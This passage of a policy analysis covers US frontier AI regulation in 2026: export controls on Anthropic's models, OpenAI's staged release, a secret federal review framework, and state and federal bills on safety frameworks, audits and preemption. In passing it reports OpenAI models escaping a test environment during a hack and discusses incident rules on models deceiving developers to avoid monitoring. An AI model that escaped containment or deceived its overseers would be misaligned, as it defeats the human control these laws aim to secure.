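The main legal question was whether using a model online counts as exporting it. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the model's code or its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Commerce concluded in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote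 use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to let Commerce control remote access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have that power.

Commerce may have had a good security reason to issue the order, but its legal basis was weak. Its best argument is that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese labs do this. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rules on releases to foreigners within the United States exempt finished software, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct source code from it. The regulation Lutnick cited also concerns military intelligence users in a short list of countries, while the order applied to foreigners from every country.

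Anthropic had no hearing before the order took effect. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required. On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Such cases are difficult because the 2018 export-control statute excludes these decisions from the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies in court.

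On 26 June, the Commerce Department allowed selected partners to use Mythos 5. Four days later, it withdrew the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, 18 days after imposing it, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

### OpenAI agrees to a limited release

Two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science policy, asked but did not order OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. The government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

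OpenAI began the limited release on 26 June. Accounts differ on how much control officials had over it. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that customers needed government clearance first. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had told the government who was taking part. OpenAI objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default", but called it the best route to a wider release within weeks. It also gave its own reason for releasing the model in phases, saying that tests could not capture every way people might misuse it.

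On 8 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model publicly the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made many changes during a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Fortune (2026). The government had published no criteria for its decision, so the public had no standard for judging those changes.

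### The unpublished framework

OpenAI had asked for a "repeatable process", and the June order gave officials until 1 August to design one. The White House announced that it had met the deadline but would not describe the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went over the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies agreed to it. The White House planned to share the details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

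The government has good reason to keep some of this secret, since a published hacking test could help attackers or let developers train a model to pass it. That reason doesn't apply to deadlines, the names of the officials responsible or any procedure for challenging a decision. Secrecy may also favour large companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A smaller developer might therefore have to plan a release without knowing whether the government will want to review it.

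In September, a coalition asked Trump to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October, and outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

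| Action | Legal authority | Published criteria | Right of appeal | What the government told the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | Presidential authority; no specific AI statute | None; the threshold is classified | None created | The full text |
| Fable 5 order, 12 June | Export-control law, read in a new way | None | Lawsuits on narrow grounds | Little at first; the press obtained the letter |
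| GPT-5.6 release, 26 June | None needed for a request | None | No formal decision to appeal | Little; OpenAI announced the request |
| Review framework, August | The June order | None | None published | That the framework exists |

The White House added another voluntary arrangement on 30 September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which calls for independent audits and stronger internal controls. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

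### Is this licensing in all but name?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government's steps together amount to licensing, though no single step does. It says the government sets the standards, influences who gets early access, and decides when the public can use a model. On this view, the Fable order is an implicit threat behind every later request, so a company can't safely refuse.

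The think tank mainly fears that officials could abuse the power to restrict models. The administration had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February over the company's blacklisting on national security grounds. Officials could in theory secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other. The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that a president may need the power to restrict a model temporarily. It wants Congress to attach conditions to that power, such as public disclosure and court review.

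The administration responds that participation is voluntary and that the order rules out compulsory licensing. It also says that advanced models create security risks that need a coordinated response. The order directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools for defending their systems. Giving them early access makes sense because they can repair flaws before criminals have the same model. Anthropic had first released Mythos to a limited group for much the same reason.

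"Licensing" is literally accurate for Fable 5, since Commerce required a licence. The term is reasonable for GPT-5.6, because OpenAI received its request less than two weeks after officials had forced a competitor's models offline. Whether the August framework also amounts to licensing is less clear. It is voluntary if companies can refuse a request and release a model without punishment, but its terms are secret and no company has publicly tested this.

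The lack of a statute is a problem even for people who think the Fable order was justified. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) argues that the government was caught by surprise and had to improvise with powers not designed for AI, and that the affected company had no due process.

### Approval without a shield

Federal approval of GPT-5.6 did not protect OpenAI from state regulation the way Northern States Power's federal licence had protected it from Minnesota's radiation limits. The June order does not mention state AI laws, and no statute lets an informal approval override them. The law firm Pillsbury noted that California and New York continued to regulate frontier models alongside the federal process. That process therefore added to the companies' burden without relieving them of state rules.

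A conflict could still arise if a state required a company to publish something that the NSA had classified. California's SB 53 largely avoids this by letting companies remove details from their public documents to protect national security.

Injury claims under state law also remain possible. OpenAI faces a class action in a San Francisco court over the Hugging Face hack. Duball reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's computer-crime law and cite the state's frontier AI law to argue that OpenAI can't escape liability by arguing that its models acted autonomously. Cooperation with federal testers did not prevent the suit, but the case is limited evidence about approvals, since the hack happened during testing and did not result from a release officials had approved.

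### Fair procedure, preemption or both?

The events of June gave companies a new reason to want a statute, but there is little sign that this changed many companies' positions. Anthropic already supported giving the government power to block unsafe models. When it objected to the Fable order, it argued that this power should come from a law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". OpenAI asked for stricter rules in September but attributed the change to more capable models.

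The companies also accepted the informal alternatives to a law that the White House offered in August and September. They may still have preferred a law, but Trump opposed legislation and Congress was deadlocked. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the September commitments as "a start".

In June, Anthropic and OpenAI mostly asked for fair procedure. Neither company asked for relief from state law in its statement about its restricted model. OpenAI also wanted preemption, but it had been requesting that in separate policy proposals since long before June, and Anthropic's support for preemption was conditional. Congress could give companies published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal while leaving every state law in force. The two companies' reaction to such a bill would show how much they want fair procedure for its own sake.

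The exit test gives a partial answer. Companies have joined a federal process that doesn't protect them from state regulation, so preemption can't be their reason for taking part. They may value the government's technical help or the credibility of its review. But they may also stay because they fear another export-control order, in which case their participation is weak evidence of what they want.

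Federal review added less testing than it might seem, because Anthropic had already worked for weeks with the US government, its British counterpart and private groups to look for weaknesses in Fable's safeguards. Its larger effects were to give the government influence over who could use a model and to delay GPT-5.6 by about two weeks and Fable 5 by 18 days. Outsiders cannot judge what the August framework adds, but they can at least compare a company's conduct with the safety framework it publishes under state law.

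## Bills in Congress compared with the state AI laws they would replace

The safety frameworks that let outsiders check an AI company's conduct come from state law. California has required them since January 2026, and New York and Illinois will start in January 2027. The main bills in Congress copy much of these three laws but differ on whether states could keep their own versions and pass stricter ones.

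### What the three state laws require

California adopted SB 53 on 29 September 2025. New York enacted the RAISE Act that December, after Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated an amendment as a condition of approving it, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the three laws as very similar and as an emerging national standard in practice.

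The state laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they identify and limit catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

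Before releasing a new model, a developer must also publish a report on the model's capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and risk assessment results, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* explains. Developers must report serious safety incidents to state officials.

Illinois and New York go beyond California in a few ways. Both require large developers to keep current filings on their ownership with a state agency. In Illinois, a developer may not operate a frontier model without that filing, which makes it a form of state registration. From 2028, Illinois will also require an independent auditor to check every year whether a company has complied with the rules on frameworks. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report, but state officials have no explicit right to see the full report.

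Illinois also barred its own cities and counties from regulating AI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Congress is considering a similar bar on state regulation.

The main weakness of these laws is that companies largely write their own standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a company could comply with California's law by publishing a framework that commits it to almost nothing, and could drop a commitment by publishing a new version. Bullock cites xAI as a company that complies with a bare framework describing its practices in general terms. An Illinois audit would check whether a company had followed its framework but would not require the company to improve a weak one.

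The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach, calling mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a reasonable argument for starting with disclosure, but for the same reason, states will probably want to change their laws as they learn from what companies disclose, and a federal ceiling would prevent them from doing so.

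### Attempts to preempt with little in return

The first major proposal to override state AI laws offered no federal safety duties in exchange. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the ten-year freeze would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models and automated decision systems, but spared laws that made AI easier to develop or use. The Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. Republicans were promoting similar language again by that November, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025).

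In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order could not override those laws itself, so its effect depended on lawsuits and other federal pressure.

According to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, Colorado's law against discrimination by automated systems became the test case. The state has since replaced that law with SB 189, which Bullock describes as less onerous and friendlier to business. Critics of the original law therefore got some of what they wanted without an Act of Congress.

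In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. It argued that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The proposal let states keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety.

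### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026 two members of the House offered a more substantial exchange in the Great American AI Act, which they released as a draft for public comment (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 freeze, had spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed to work with him after Anthropic announced Mythos, its model with unusual hacking abilities.

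| Provision | California | New York | Illinois | Federal draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Company sets the content | Similar, with some state power to make rules | Similar | Similar, but the Commerce Department could set a minimum quality |
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Required outside audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028, on compliance | Every six months, on compliance and adequacy |
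| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Same as New York | $1 million per violation per day |
| Whistleblowers protected | Those who report dangers or violations | None under this law | Same as California | Those who report violations of federal AI law |

The federal requirements for safety frameworks closely follow California's. The main addition is that the Commerce Department could set rules for the frameworks' "form, manner, and minimum quality". The department could then require a company like xAI to publish a more useful framework, which California has no realistic way to do.

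The draft's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents matches California's but is longer than the 72 hours allowed in the other two states. The draft would shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there were an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A longer deadline gives a company more time to find out what happened but delays any warning to other companies.

The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) defines an incident more broadly than the state laws in one respect and more narrowly in another. It includes a failure of a model's safety measures even if nobody is hurt, and it would probably treat a repeat of the Hugging Face hack, in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment, as a loss of control. The same event might not count under the state laws, which generally require actual harm such as death, injury or property loss,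 according to the Future of Privacy Forum. But the draft leaves out cases where a model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring, which the state laws cover.

The audit provisions are the draft's biggest advance on state law. Large developers would have to hire a federally licensed auditor within a year of the bill's passage and every six months after that. The auditor would judge whether the company's precautions were adequate and whether it had followed its own framework. CAISI, the federal body that tests AI models, would license the auditors and could order extra audits after an incident. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI.

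Licensing addresses a problem with audits in Illinois, where companies will choose and pay their own auditors. Bullock expects auditors there to compete to cause the least trouble, because SB 315 gives no state agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them. The industry group TechNet complained to Illinois legislators that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). Under the federal draft, CAISI would write such standards.

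The draft is less clear about what happens after a bad audit. CAISI could penalise a company for failing to hire an auditor or withholding records, but Bullock points out that the company might not have to act on the auditor's recommendations.

It is unclear whether the federal penalties are stronger. A company that failed to publish its framework for 30 days could owe up to $30 million under the draft. If a court treated the same failure as a single first violation of a state law, the maximum would be $1 million. But the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the state laws do not clearly cap the penalty for a continuing violation at $1 million a day, so a state might be able to penalise several violations on the same day.

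The federal draft's whistleblower provision is clearly weaker than California's. California protects an employee who reasonably believes that a developer's activities endanger the public, according to ZwillGen. The federal draft would protect only people who report violations of federal AI law. Dangerous work on AI can be legal, so an employee who warned the government about it might get no federal protection. The draft also doesn't require companies to give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally, as California and Illinois do.

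### What counts as "specifically regulating" development?

In exchange for the new federal duties, the draft would bar states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still enforce generally applicable laws and regulate what happens after a model's release.

Trahan's office said the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It also expected the draft to override a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another that covers labelling of AI-generated content.

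Other laws are harder to classify. Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act aims to protect children who use chatbots and applies to the companies that operate them, so it appears to regulate a product after release. But Bullock argues that companies may be able to comply with such laws only by changing how they train a model or adjust it with further training (fine-tuning). The draft counts both as development.

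Suppose a state requires a chatbot to avoid encouraging self-harm when it talks to a child. If a filter added to the finished chatbot works well enough, the law regulates the product's operation and would probably survive. If filters keep failing and the company has to retrain the model, a court might decide that the law regulates development. Whether the law survives could then depend on how well filters work, and could change as the technology improves.

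No existing federal law uses the phrase "specifically regulating" to preempt state law, so judges would have little direct guidance. The phrase is narrower than "relating to", which could cover any state law that mentioned AI. It is probably broader than "expressly regulates", the wording of the federal law on spam email, which overrides only state laws that name the preempted subject.

Courts have often looked at what a state law does in practice. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, California had written one of its rules as a ban on selling certain meat, but the Supreme Court overrode it because the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". If judges took the same approach to AI, a state couldn't save a rule about training just by addressing it to the companies that sell chatbots.

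### Was it a fair exchange?

Bullock thinks the federal duties in the draft are the best yet proposed, but that the bill as written would do more harm than good. One argument for the duties is that AI may create serious national security problems within ten years, and possibly within two. Only the federal government could realistically handle these problems, and it can't build a competent regulator in a few months, so it should start now, even if the first rules add only a little to state law.

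Bullock objects to how much state law the draft would override. Besides the frontier laws, it would almost certainly displace parts of a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, as well as Colorado's SB 189. More importantly, it would stop states from responding to new risks in 2027, 2028 and 2029. Congress has found it much harder than states have to pass AI laws, so after the first federal law it might not pass another for some time.

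Bullock would accept a narrower exchange, in which Congress replaces state rules on frontier transparency, incident reports and audits with federal rules on the same subjects. This seems like a good test for any preemption clause because readers could compare what each side gives up.

Other critics rejected the draft more completely. According to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, said it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Haworth added that it gave nothing in return, which overstates the case because the draft includes licensed auditors. The group's polls found that 56 percent of Obernolte's constituents and 63 percent of Trahan's opposed weakening their states' AI laws. The polls are weak evidence of opposition to the draft, because at least one question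 described Obernolte's work as an effort to weaken California's laws.

Supporters of broader preemption were also unhappy. The White House, in its March proposal, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, favoured a broad national standard. Londono (2026) wrote for Cato in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal law would have to be "a unifying, preemptive statute" because a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing.

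The complaint about a patchwork is strongest for state laws on how companies use AI, which the draft would mostly preserve. It would override state laws on frontier development, which vary less. A company that sells hiring software in 20 states could still face 20 sets of rules, while an AI lab would no longer have to follow three nearly identical frontier laws. But state frontier laws might not stay this similar. CSIS lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that could have diverged as they moved through those legislatures.

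The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed the draft. Industry opposition suggests that three years of limited preemption did not win over every company facing new duties, though the groups may have objected to any of many other provisions. The draft's 45 sections covered subjects as varied as school courses and notice of layoffs caused by AI.

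### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill based on the draft's safety provisions, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that the sponsors still wanted a uniform national standard to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

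The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) classifies developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development, must publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it follows the framework. For a "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent, a licensed auditor must also judge whether the developer's precautions are adequate.

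The spending test would cover some companies that the state laws miss. A start-up that spent $2 billion on training and earned only $100 million in three years would have to publish a framework under the bill but would not be subject to California's large-developer duties. However, it would avoid the more demanding review of adequacy, even if its models were as dangerous as a larger company's. In June's draft, annual revenue above $500 million was enough to trigger that review.

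An auditor would assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. This is hard to judge because the benefits are uncertain and the chance of disaster is small. The bill gives auditors a reason to be careful, because they would lose their licence if a model they had approved turned out to fall short, unless they had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. The bill also requires the Commerce Department to write rules on when a company must take corrective action, which partly addresses Bullock's criticism of the June draft.

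The public would see less of the adequacy reviews than of the frameworks. The bill would exempt auditors' assessment reports from freedom of information requests and give licensed auditors broad immunity from lawsuits, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*. People could still sue over death or serious injury caused by an auditor's wilful misconduct. Some secrecy is justified because the reports could reveal how to misuse a model. But the secrecy and immunity together would leave the Commerce Department as the main check on a careless auditor.

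The sponsors also changed which incidents companies must report. They added cases in which a model deceives its developers, which brought the bill closer to state law, but removed the general duty to report failed safety measures. A safeguard that failed without hurting anyone might therefore go unreported unless it led to loss of control or theft of the model.

The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for frameworks, and companies would have at least a year from the bill's passage to publish them. If Congress displaced California's law on the day the bill passed, no law would require a framework until the federal duty began. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping state law in force until then, as it did for nutrition labels in 1990.

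### The Senate considers a power to block models

In September, Reuters reported that senators were drafting a bill with stricter duties for AI companies. It would require them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the federal government block the release of models it judged unsafe (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A company could challenge such a decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

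Majority leader John Thune and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, were negotiating with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They had not published a text, and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

A power to block releases would go further than the House bills and OpenAI's June blueprint, and closer to what Anthropic had proposed. Court review would also give companies more protection than Anthropic had when the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5. If the final text matched these reports, it would be the clearest example yet of Congress offering to preempt state laws in exchange for heavy federal duties on companies. But a blocking power protects the public only if federal officials use it, and states would no longer have the power to act if those officials didn't.

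### November's proposals for a federal floor

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The revised bill would set federal minimum standards and leave stronger state laws in place. The timing may reflect the midterm elections two weeks earlier, in which Democrats won control of both chambers of the next Congress. Trahan had accepted preemption in June to get a bipartisan bill, and after the elections she had less reason to offer it.

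The same day, three other House members, Sara Jacobs (D-CA), Don Beyer (D-VA) and Celeste Maloy (R-UT), published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Their bill would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks, with civil penalties for violations. It would also give the government emergency authority to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger.

Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy said it "leaves room for Utah and other states" to adopt their own safeguards. Maloy's support shows that at least one Republican will back federal safety duties without preemption, but it doesn't show that enough Republicans would do so to pass the bill.

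### Will AI companies accept a floor?

The November proposals are the closest Congress has come to applying the price test to AI, because they offer federal rules similar to those in earlier bills but without preempting stricter state laws. If a company supported the FRONTIER Act in July and opposed it in November, that would show that preemption was a large part of why it had supported the bill.

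That comparison is not yet possible. As far as is publicly known, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta have neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected a federal floor, and they have said little publicly about the earlier federal bills. They have had little time to respond to the two November proposals, which sponsors announced without full texts. The companies' conduct in Illinois and their own policy proposals give only indirect evidence of their views.

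| Company | Evidence from state laws and its own proposals | What it suggests about a federal floor |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Supported Illinois's law but asked Congress in June to preempt state laws on frontier risks | Could go either way |
| Anthropic | Supported Illinois's law and would accept preemption only in exchange for strong federal rules | More likely to accept one |
| Google | Supported some state laws and did not explicitly ask for preemption | Might accept one |
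| Microsoft | Proposed federal licensing in 2023 and later criticised the patchwork | Unclear |
| Meta | Opposed any review that delays a release | Likely to oppose strict duties with or without preemption |

OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the Illinois law as it went through the legislature, and Anthropic's representatives attended the signing. According to Dougherty, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told an Illinois Senate committee that the federal government was best placed to lead, but that the three states could "help create a de facto national direction of travel". This shows that OpenAI can accept state rules it considers well aligned, but not that it would accept a federal law that let any state go further.

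For companies that already comply with state law, a federal floor should cost only slightly more in the short term than a ceiling. Suppose the three state laws cost a company 10 units a year, a federal law with licensed audits would cost 15, and 8 units of the work satisfy both. The company would pay 17 under a floor, which keeps the state laws in force, and 15 under a ceiling, which replaces them. Saving 2 units is unlikely to decide the company's position on a major bill.

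A company that strongly opposed the floor would therefore probably be worried about future state laws. It might fear that those laws would conflict, which is a good reason to want uniformity, or just that they would be stricter. Its response to a ceiling that rose to match the strictest state law would help show which of these it feared.

### Prospects in the next Congress

None of these federal proposals had become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* shows that the FRONTIER Act went to two House committees and lists no later action as of September. If Congress does not pass the bill before it lapses in January, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

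Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms, though the elections could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Democratic majorities will make a broad federal ceiling on state rules harder to pass, but Democrats will still need Republican support because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate.

They will also need President Trump's signature or the two-thirds majorities required to override a veto. Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the threat of a veto could push Congress towards lighter rules. The threat could also revive the exchange that Obernolte and Trahan tried in June, since preemption is what the administration has most consistently wanted from an AI bill.

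State law will keep changing in the meantime. New York's and Illinois's frontier AI laws take effect on 1 January 2027, days before the new Congress begins. The first annual audits in Illinois are due to start a year later.
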